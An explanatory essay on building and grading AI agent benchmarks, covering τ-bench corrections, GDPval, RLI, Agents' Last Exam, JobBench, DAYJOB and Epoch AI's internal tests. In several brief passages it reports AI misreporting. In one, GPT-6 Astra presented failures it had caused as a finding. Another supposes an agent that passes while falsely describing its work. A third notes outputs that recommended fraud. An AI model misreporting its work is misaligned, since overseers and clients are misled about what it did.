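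After the corrections, GPT-5 moved from last place to first in the airline domain, 20 points ahead of Qwen. The original scores were within 6 points of one another, too close to rank the models on 50 tasks. Some of the improvement probably comes from the longer customer instructions, which made the tasks clearer as well as fairer.

The only reliable way to correct an old score is to run the model again on the repaired test. Dividing the old score by the ceiling is unreliable because models differ in how often they pass faulty tasks by luck or by making the same mistake as the answer key. With a ceiling of 70%, this method turns the original airline scores into about 65% for GPT-5, 73% for Claude and 70% for Qwen. The result is almost exactly right for Claude, but 14 points too low for GPT-5 and 12 too high for Qwen.

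### Interpreting a saturated test

Telecom scores now reach 99%, but the best airline scores are much lower. AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline* listed a top score of 76.5% in August 2026, and OpenRouter's December leader scored 80%. Stanford AIMS Lab's description of the airline test as saturated could still be right if most of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks. On a fully repaired version, the same scores would leave room for better agents. Without the version number, it isn't clear which case applies.

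If a tenth of the telecom tasks rejected correct solutions, no agent could score 99% without cheating, so the near-perfect scores rule out that problem. The simulated customer must also be making very few mistakes that cause a task to fail, because the 6% rate that Barres and colleagues originally found would keep most agents well below 99%.

The scores are weaker evidence of general skill at technical support. According to *Tau3 Bench*, the code that combines faults into telecom tasks is public, so a developer can generate many more tasks like those in the test. Sierra's software also includes an interface for training agents, with separate training and test tasks. A model trained on such tasks could become excellent at fixing the 15 groups of faults without getting much better at helping customers with anything else.

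Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2* shows how uneven the results can be:

| Model | Telecom | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 95% | 66% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 49.2% | 67.8% |

Qwen led by 29 points in telecom and trailed by 5 in retail. Training on tasks like the telecom ones could produce this pattern. But Qwen might be better at following a troubleshooting guide, and errors in the retail tasks might hide some of its ability. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

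New tasks could help show whether high scores come from training on similar tasks. A benchmark builder could add a fault from outside the 15 groups, such as a phone that rejects secure connections because its date is wrong, and a page of instructions for repairing it. The builder could also rename the tools and reorder the guide without changing the repairs. If models that score 95% on the published tasks did nearly as well on these, training on similar tasks would be a less likely explanation for their scores. If they dropped to 60%, the published score would mostly reflect familiarity with the test, provided the new tasks were not longer or more complicated than the old ones.

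A saturated benchmark is still useful for detecting when an agent gets worse. If a company switches its agent to a cheaper model and the agent's score on the 114 telecom tasks falls from 98% to 85%, the drop is too large to be chance.

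## Building and grading tests of professional deliverables

A report for a client has no gold state, since a client might reasonably accept many different versions. A test of such work needs realistic assignments and a way to recognise acceptable products without listing them all in advance.

### Drawing tasks from experts' own work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, takes its tasks from work that professionals do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and shipping clerks.

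Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished product, and often some reference files. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans as examples of these products. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Each task went through about five human reviews, which included checking that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information supplied.

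The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores discussed below come from these.

When a task is built from a professional's finished work, that work shows that the task is possible, much as replaying a known solution does for a tool-use task. It also gives graders something to compare a model's work with. But professionals can contribute only work they can hand over. GDPval leaves out tasks that need confidential personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people.

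### Asking experts which product is better

GDPval's graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. A grader reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. At launch, each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

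When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 at about 39% and GPT-4o, a year older, at about 12%. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. In a later round of expert comparisons, the best model reached roughly 74%.

Because ties count as wins for the model, a score of 50% is slightly below parity with experts, although it is often called parity. If a model's work were exactly as good as a professional's and experts called a tie in 10% of comparisons, the model would win 45%, tie 10%, and score 55%.

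A narrow loss and a disaster also count the same in the score. To separate them, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 products that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for errors like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, these figures suggest roughly 18% of its products were unfit for use, including about 2% that were dangerous. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's product was the better one.

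Expert grading is slow. An expert's first reading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at median wages. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model, although an expert who ranks several products for the same task needs less time for each.

OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader. To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 0 if the professional's product was better, 1 if the model's was, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict H and an automatic verdict A is then

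agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

The automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Choosing 0 or 1 at random would give 50%, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It agreed less with experts on output from the stronger OpenAI models, which matters because the grader runs on GPT-5 and language models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI doesn't use it to replace experts.

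The most recent GDPval scores come from a different procedure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a judge panel compares products for the 220 public tasks. The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by d points should win

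1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. A lead of 9 points means winning about 51%, and each rating has a margin of about ±26, so the top three are effectively tied. The scale's fixed point is a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Opus should beat it about 82% of the time, but a rating of 1866 doesn't show how often Opus would beat a professional.

All these scores are for one-shot work. The model gets a detailed request and delivers its product, but it can't ask what the client meant or revise a draft after feedback. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in two similar benchmarks as relatively self-contained too. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detailed requests help by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests,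 and struggled in particular to work out the context.

### Asking whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

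For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's product as the commissioned work. The headline score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first and found that they often failed to capture the quality of the work, especially in design. A logo can have the right name, colours and file format and still look amateurish. An evaluator who looks at the whole product can reject it without defining "amateurish" in advance.

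At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this doesn't show that their grading was more reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of projects would also agree 94.4% of the time. The paper predicts that agreement will fall as the products become more complex. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment, which is enough to spot a corrupted file but probably not to assess a nearly professional building design.

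Scores have risen a great deal since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate, human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave the top score as 16.1% in July, a difference of less than one project. The previous best was 4.17%. The rise reflects better harnesses as well as better models. The new harnesses allowed up to 24 hours per project and included a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, because it costs more to run, and $50 for the others.

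The automatic judge in the table is an agent that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center for AI Safety tuned it so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%. On the two newer models, it passed two to three times as many projects as human graders did, though it still ranked the models well.

One bathroom design shows why such judging is hard. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at its geometry to discover this.

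### Checking the product with code

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, avoids human graders by using work that a program can check. Its 1,490 tasks come from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed, in 55 fields from manufacturing to law. About a tenth of the tasks are public.

Grading against a checkable target limits which tasks can enter the test. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no such target. They accept the task of reproducing an existing game, because a program can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the results. Reproducing a game still takes a lot of skill, but the agent doesn't have to decide what would make a good one.

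Most tasks use a rule that Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score:

score = gate × quality

The gate is 1 if the product meets a basic requirement and 0 otherwise, and quality runs from 0 to 1. For a program that guides a cutting machine, the gate might require that the tool never collides with anything, and quality might measure how closely the finished surface matches the design. A program that would cut a nearly perfect part and then crash the machine scores 0. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce a video clip, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code combines the answers.

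At launch, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. No configuration passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks (2.6%). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists newer scores of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The page is marked as archived, and Snorkel AI now describes a version 1.1 with 122 public tasks, so later scores won't be directly comparable.

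Opus's average score was 63.2%, well above its pass rate, because many of its products earned partial credit. The pass rate is the better measure for a buyer who needs finished work, but a developer can learn more from the average score because it also rises when a bad product becomes mediocre.

### Breaking the work into criteria

A rubric is a compromise between holistic judgment and grading by code. Experts decide in advance what a good deliverable must contain, and a language model usually checks the deliverable for each item.

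*JobBench* has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a survey of more than 1,500 people to choose duties that workers would like to hand over to AI. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material, so one task involves water-quality data from several years and official guidance on safe levels.

The tasks have 35.6 criteria on average, grouped into chains, and a chain earns its weight only if the product meets every criterion in it:

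score = Σ wᵣzᵣ / Σ wᵣ

Here wᵣ is the weight of chain r, and zᵣ is 1 if all its criteria are met and 0 otherwise. In the water task, a chain could require the agent to use the correct safety limit, find the readings above it and name the communities affected. An agent that used the wrong limit but still named the right communities would get no credit for that chain, because its answer was right by luck.

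The best of the paper's 36 configurations, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, earned an average of 45.9% of the available credit on the harder half of the tasks. This doesn't mean that it completed 45.9% of them.

Li and colleagues report that 95.4% of the rubric was passed by at least one agent at some point, and take this as evidence that the criteria are achievable. But the figure is high largely because they kept only tasks where agents' combined attempts had passed more than 90% of the rubric. This filter removes broken criteria, but also removes sound tasks with parts that no current agent can do.

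*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI, tests whether agents notice things the client didn't ask about. Requests average 49 words in the healthcare version and 81 in the finance version, compared with 337 in GDPval's public set. The agent typically gets about 20 files, many of them irrelevant.

In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out today. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors totaling $132,000, but missed this one and said there was no other reason to hold the reports.

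The tax version followed in October 2026. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), it has 50 environments with 1,789 files, including tax returns, payroll records, contracts and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. One client believes his company operates only in Alabama, but a crew log shows work in five states, so the company may owe taxes in all five.

An attempt passes the tax test if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. The three highest pass rates are 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), 9.6% (Fable 5.1) and 9.2% (Opus 5.5). With 50 tasks, these differences are far too small to rank the three models.

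The pass mark has a large effect on such scores. In the healthcare version, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of attempts when it had to meet every criterion and 62.4% when it had to meet 90% of them. The headline scores for tax and healthcare use different pass marks, so a reader who compared the 10.8% for tax with the 24.7% for healthcare would underestimate how much harder the tax tasks seem to be.

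### A report that scores 85% and can't be used

Suppose a small company asks for a report on whether to renew its office lease or move. The lease will renew automatically for five years unless the company gives written notice by 30 June. An agent delivers its report on 1 June, and a grader applies this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the five-year cost of staying | 25 | Yes |
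| Calculates the five-year cost of two other offices | 25 | Yes |
| Lists the repairs the company must pay for if it leaves | 15 | Yes |
| States the 30 June deadline for giving notice | 15 | No |
| Makes a recommendation that follows from the figures | 10 | Yes |
| Presents the results clearly in two pages | 10 | Yes |

The report scores 85 out of 100, above the pass mark of 80. The company reads it, decides to move, and writes to the landlord in August, after the lease has renewed. All the calculations were correct, but the company is now committed to its current office for five more years.

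A critical-failure rule, which works like Claw-Eval's safety factor and the gates in Agents' Last Exam, prevents this verdict. The author marks certain criteria as critical, and missing any of them multiplies the score by 0:

final score = 85 × 0 = 0

A second report states the deadline but runs to five untidy pages. It scores 90 under this rule, but would fail if every criterion were required.

| Rule | Report without the deadline | Untidy report |
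|---|---|---|
| At least 80 points | Pass | Pass |
| At least 80 points and no critical failure | Fail | Pass |
| Every criterion | Fail | Fail |

The company could use the untidy report, so the middle rule gives the most sensible verdicts here.

The author could instead give the deadline more weight. Raising it from 15 to 22 would lower the bad report's score to 85/107, or 79%, so it would fail. But this stops working when a task has several critical points. With a pass mark of 80%, each of them needs more than a fifth of the total weight, so a rubric has room for at most four, and four would leave less than a fifth of the weight for everything else.

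The home-sale case in DAYJOB: Tax is a real example. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates qualify, but she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time.

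An answer that omits the deadline could still meet a 95% pass mark. When all criteria count equally, as in the healthcare and finance versions, a rubric with 20 or more criteria allows at least one miss. Finley and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the fund reports. An agent could find the $25.7 million error, recommend releasing the reports too early, and still pass at 95%.

Whether Anna's deadline should be critical is debatable. The lease report will cause harm if the company follows it without checking the lease, but Anna loses her tax break only if the sale is delayed by more than seven months beyond the later of her two dates. Surge AI argues that a tax adviser should raise the issue anyway, and that seems right, but some advisers would call the omission a serious weakness rather than a reason to reject the whole answer. Ideally, several experts would independently decide whether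 each criterion is critical before anyone sees the models' answers.

A rubric should also have few critical criteria, because each one gives the judge another chance to reject good work by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a report meets, and a rubric has five critical ones, about 10% of faultless reports will get a zero. Requiring every criterion to be met is riskier still. The median public finance task in DAYJOB has 57.5 criteria, so even a judge that wrongly failed 1% of them would reject about 44% of perfect products, assuming independent errors.

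### Choosing between experts, rubrics and code

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts benchmarks by who or what does the grading. *Work Agents* lists expert assessment for GDPval, rules for Agents' Last Exam and a language model for APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work. Applying the three kinds of grader to the lease report shows how they differ:

| | Expert comparison | Weighted rubric | Executable check |
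|---|---|---|---|
| Where most of the work goes | Reading every new product | Writing the criteria | Writing and testing the program |
| Missing the 30 June deadline | Loses if the expert notices | Loses 15 points | Fails if the program looks for the date |
| An error nobody foresaw | The expert may notice | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
| An unusual but good format | The expert can accept it | The judge can usually accept it | The program may be unable to read it |

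Expert comparison is the best choice when quality is hard to define, as with a logo or an advertisement. But averaging the verdicts can hide a critical failure. For example, if a report leaves out a critical deadline, six of nine experts might notice and vote against it, while the other three prefer it for its clear layout. The report would still earn a third of a win for that task.

A rubric is more helpful when experts can say what the work must contain, and developers can use it to see what went wrong. It is also cheap to reuse. Li and colleagues graded a full run of JobBench for about $2 with a small model, and its scores were within 0.7% of those from a judge that cost about 20 times as much. However, neither of these judges is an expert, and two judges can give the same average score while disagreeing about individual reports.

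Code is the most reliable way to check anything exact. A program can recalculate the cost of each office, confirm that the spreadsheet opens, and check whether the report gives a notice date. It can't easily assess whether the date is prominent enough for a busy manager to act on.

A builder can use code to check the figures, a rubric to check the required content, and experts to read a sample of the deliverables that passed. The experts should look for serious problems that the rubric missed, and the builder can then add criteria for those problems.

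### Objections and replies

A common worry is that appearance sways human graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work, especially the layout, removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on RLI, says AI succeeds with logos partly because its polished images influence evaluators (Human Resources Director, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026).

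Appearance is a legitimate part of professional work, though. A client who receives a report covered in black squares has a good reason to prefer another one. Grading goes wrong when appearance makes up for a serious error. Sehwag gives the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which nobody would pay for. A grader can avoid this by checking the dimensions first and judging the appearance only if they are right.

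GDPval's graders may also have recognised some of the AI models' work. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Removing such clues would mean editing the work the graders are supposed to judge.

Experts also agree with one another only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Taking nine verdicts per task helps if the disagreements are partly random, but it won't correct for a preference that most experts share, such as one for longer reports. Some disagreement is reasonable when both products are good, and forcing experts to agree would make the test worse. A test builder can learn more by asking each expert whether the product is usable and, separately, whether it is better than the alternative. Two lawyers might agree that both briefs are usable but prefer different ones.

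Rubrics have a different weakness, since an agent earns credit only for what their authors foresaw. An agent can earn credit on Anna's rubric for mentioning August 2027 only because a tax expert thought of it. If an agent noticed a problem the expert had missed, it would get no credit for it. An agent could also collect points by listing every risk it can think of, leaving the client to work out which ones matter.

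DAYJOB discourages such lists with prohibitions, which are criteria that a product fails if it contains a particular mistake. In the fund task, an agent loses credit if it objects to a price that is correct. Prohibitions make up 16% of the criteria in healthcare and 8% in the public finance tasks. Prohibitions also depend on someone foreseeing the mistake. Surge AI describes one tax case in which Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, and advised them on that basis without verifying it. A rubric that checked only the retirement calculations would have missed this.

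Some of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI sells data and expert labour to AI developers. So do Scale AI, which co-created RLI, and Mercor, the company behind *APEX-Agents* (2026), where the best agent scored 24.0% at launch. Low scores help these companies advertise, because they sell the means to improve the models. OpenAI has a different conflict of interest, because GDPval evaluates OpenAI's own products.

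This is a reason to check the tests, but it doesn't show the scores are wrong. OpenAI published launch results in which a competitor's model came first. Surge AI has released all 50 healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks, with the rubrics and grading software, so an independent doctor or accountant can judge whether the criteria are fair. RLI is harder to check because 230 of its 240 projects are private. A sponsor could keep the tasks private and still let outside experts inspect a random sample of tasks, products and verdicts under a confidentiality agreement.

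## Comparing what the two kinds of test cover

Customer-service tests like the τ-bench family and deliverable tests like GDPval and RLI differ in much more than their graders:

| | Tool-use tests | Deliverable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the goal | The task's author, in the simulated customer's hidden instructions | A professional or client, in a written request |
| Acceptable answers | Usually one final state, sometimes any state that meets set conditions | Many |
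| What the grader examines | A database or other state, and sometimes a few facts in the messages | The finished product |
| Contact with a user | Throughout the episode | None after the request |
| Written rules | A domain policy | Few beyond the request, since most professional standards are unwritten |
| Length of work | About 10 minutes of conversation | For a person, 7 hours on average in GDPval and 29 in RLI |
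| Side effects | The agent fails if they change the graded state | Mostly impossible, since the agent only produces files |
| Revision after feedback | The customer can correct the agent during the conversation | None |

Some tests don't fit either column. For example, Terminal-Bench has no customer, and SWE-bench runs code to grade a real product, a fix to a program.

### What each kind leaves out

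A deliverable test can check whether a report like the one on the office lease gives good advice about moving. It won't show whether the agent could then ask a manager to confirm the decision, send the notice to the right landlord and leave the company's other leases alone. A tool-use test can check all of that, but only because its author has already decided that the company should leave.

A deliverable test can therefore be long and difficult without involving a conversation or a live database. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents also isolate the work from a company's policies, processes and strategy. APEX-Agents comes closest to a real office, because its folders contain duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. But about 90% of its tasks require a text answer, so the agent rarely has to produce a file.

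Tool-use tests usually have a more stable environment. Every τ-bench airline task is set on the same afternoon in 2024, whereas over half of GDPval's tasks require research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks with links that no longer worked. They estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for an agent that can look up what happened.

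Some business tasks end in changes to data rather than a document. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test with more than 600 private tasks, in which the agent works in a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources with 43.3%. The grader checks only the resulting data, not the agent's reply, so an agent could pass and still give its manager a false account of its work.

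### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It uses two classification trees built from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. One divides work into 23 job families, then into occupations and their tasks. The other divides it into 41 detailed skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

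GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every branch of the trees that the task involved. For instance, a request to check a law firm's budget might count as both legal and financial work. To limit the cost, the researchers took tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until further batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks.

Most of the benchmark work was in the computer and mathematical family, which accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other families that also rely heavily on computers received very little attention:

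| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The shares are out of 19,179 examples, presumably because one task can count towards several families. Legal work therefore has only about 58 examples across all 43 benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders choose work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. This fits tests like τ-bench, where each task needs one correct ending, which is easier to define for a refund than for a legal negotiation.

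The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the skill is to it. (The paper puts the total below 5%, although these figures add up to 5.5%.) They test interaction with other people very little, but the 43 benchmarks surveyed don't include the τ-bench family, which has some of the best-known tests of that skill.

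A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee variety. WebShop, an online shopping test, has 12,251 tasks, but the paper's percentages imply that they cover 2 of the 23 job families. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 11, and all the benchmarks together cover 13. The bar for coverage is low, because a single task is enough to cover a family.

### How far to trust the mapping

Two people checked GPT-5's labels for 90 randomly chosen tasks, and agreement was about 90%. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but the sample is too small to show how well GPT-5 recognises the rarest categories. If only 0.3% of examples are legal, a random sample of 90 will probably contain none. Still, even if GPT-5 had missed half of the legal examples, their true share would be only about 0.6%.

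The choice of benchmarks probably affects the survey's results more than labelling errors do. The survey sampled about 300 tasks each from most of the large benchmarks, so a field with many separate benchmarks, such as programming, gets a bigger share. RLI contributed only nine tasks because nearly all of its 240 projects are private. The survey also came out before DAYJOB's tax test and some other new tests of professional work, so the gaps may be smaller now.

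GPT-5 also labelled tasks by subject, but a subject label doesn't show how realistic a task is. Explaining what a contract is and negotiating one could both count as legal work. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish between a task's relevance to a job and how well it represents the job.

Benchmarks may not need to match the labour market, either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields they expect to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

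This is a sensible way to follow the strongest models in those fields. But a test limited to the fields where its authors expect AI to have the most impact can't show whether that expectation is wrong. A government that wants to know which workers AI could affect needs something closer to Wang and colleagues' approach. The two approaches overlap on law, which GDPx includes and most older benchmarks neglect.

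### Longer work

Wang and colleagues also estimated how complex a task agents can complete reliably. They used a program to divide each agent's trajectory into meaningful steps, such as changing the layout of a slide, and counted the steps in each part of the work. They then defined an agent's autonomy level as

autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

where SR(k) is the agent's success rate on work with k steps and H is the success rate that the user requires. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 70% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy level is 3 for a user who requires 80%, but only 1 for a user who requires 90%. The second user could still use the agent for longer work by dividing it into single steps and checking each one.

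In software engineering, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. In most other fields, few tasks had more than six steps, so the results can't show how agents would do on longer work. This seriously limits their use for predicting performance in a job, where writing a single report might take dozens of steps.

### Whether one score predicts another

If tool-use scores predicted deliverable scores, a buyer could run only the cheaper test. Both scores rise across generations of models. GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and scored about 12% on GDPval, while GPT-5 passed 81% of the corrected retail tasks and scored about 39% on GDPval. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two tests would show this pattern. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, and needs to know whether the two tests rank those models in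 the same order.

The published scores are little help in comparing the two kinds of test, because the leaderboards rarely cover the same models at the same time. GPT-5.5 led the τ-Banking test in May 2026, but its automation rate on RLI was 6.3%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is about five projects out of 240 and could easily be chance. A proper comparison would rank perhaps 20 current models on both kinds of task, using the same harness throughout.

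Two sets of deliverable tasks can also disagree with each other. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, has extended GDPval with new tasks that it keeps private. Its leaderboard gives these scores:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
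| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last of the five on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.2. Most of the disagreement comes from Fable 5, and without it the correlation is 0.6. The other four have public scores within 1.5 points of one another, so their order on the public tasks means little.

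The drop of 13 to 27 points in scores could come from training on the public tasks or similar ones, or from harder tasks or stricter grading in Mercor's version. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are inadequate, but its basic point is reasonable. Even a test with the same format and occupations may not predict how a model does on new tasks.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

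Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has compared benchmark scores with AI performance on its own employees' work. The idea began when one researcher tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

The organisation expanded the test in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

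In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to human work. The paper explains why this still counts as failure. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who received this report would have to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, even if most of the report was good.

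Newer models were given the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to review its own report may not fix its flaws.

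One reason for the 17-point gap may be that a single index score combines quite different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that mainly wanted programming help would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

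GDPx ranks the newer models in yet another order. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they found it weak at software engineering. Their ranking is compatible with Epoch's results, because an agent could be excellent at chip design and poor at writing short research reports. For the same reason, neither ranking is a safe guide to how well the models would do a third kind of work.

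### Few tasks and a high standard

Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks. If the November test had about the same number, whether the 17-point lead is real depends on how much the gap between Fable and Astra varied from task to task. If the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around the average gap would be about ±13 points, so the lead would probably be real. If it was 30 points, the interval would be about ±20, and the lead could be luck. With one attempt per task, the test also doesn't show how much each model's work varies between attempts.

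The standard is demanding because an output has to meet every criterion. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it will meet all 20 on 36% of tasks. People often miss some criteria on their first attempt too, and their colleagues ask for changes. A fairer comparison with an employee would give the model one round of comments and measure how much of a colleague's time the process took.

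The choice of tasks also makes AI look a little worse in the headline result than it should. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators remove each task that models learn to do, no model will ever pass a task in the current set, however much work the organisation has automated. They could avoid this by continuing to report results on the removed tasks separately.

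These problems make the exact scores uncertain, but they don't explain away mistakes like Astra's false finding. Epoch's employees also know what good work looks like in their organisation, an advantage over outside graders who have never had to use the product. An organisation with different needs might still accept some of the work Epoch rejected. For example, Epoch marked down a chart by Fable 5.1 for being cluttered, but an analyst who wanted all the figures in one place might have preferred it.

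### When the tests pass and the experts object

An index and Epoch's work differ in both their tasks and their graders, so comparing them is less informative than grading the same work in two ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with agents' fixes for SWE-bench tasks in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers of the original software projects reviewed the fixes as they would a colleague's contribution, and would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests.

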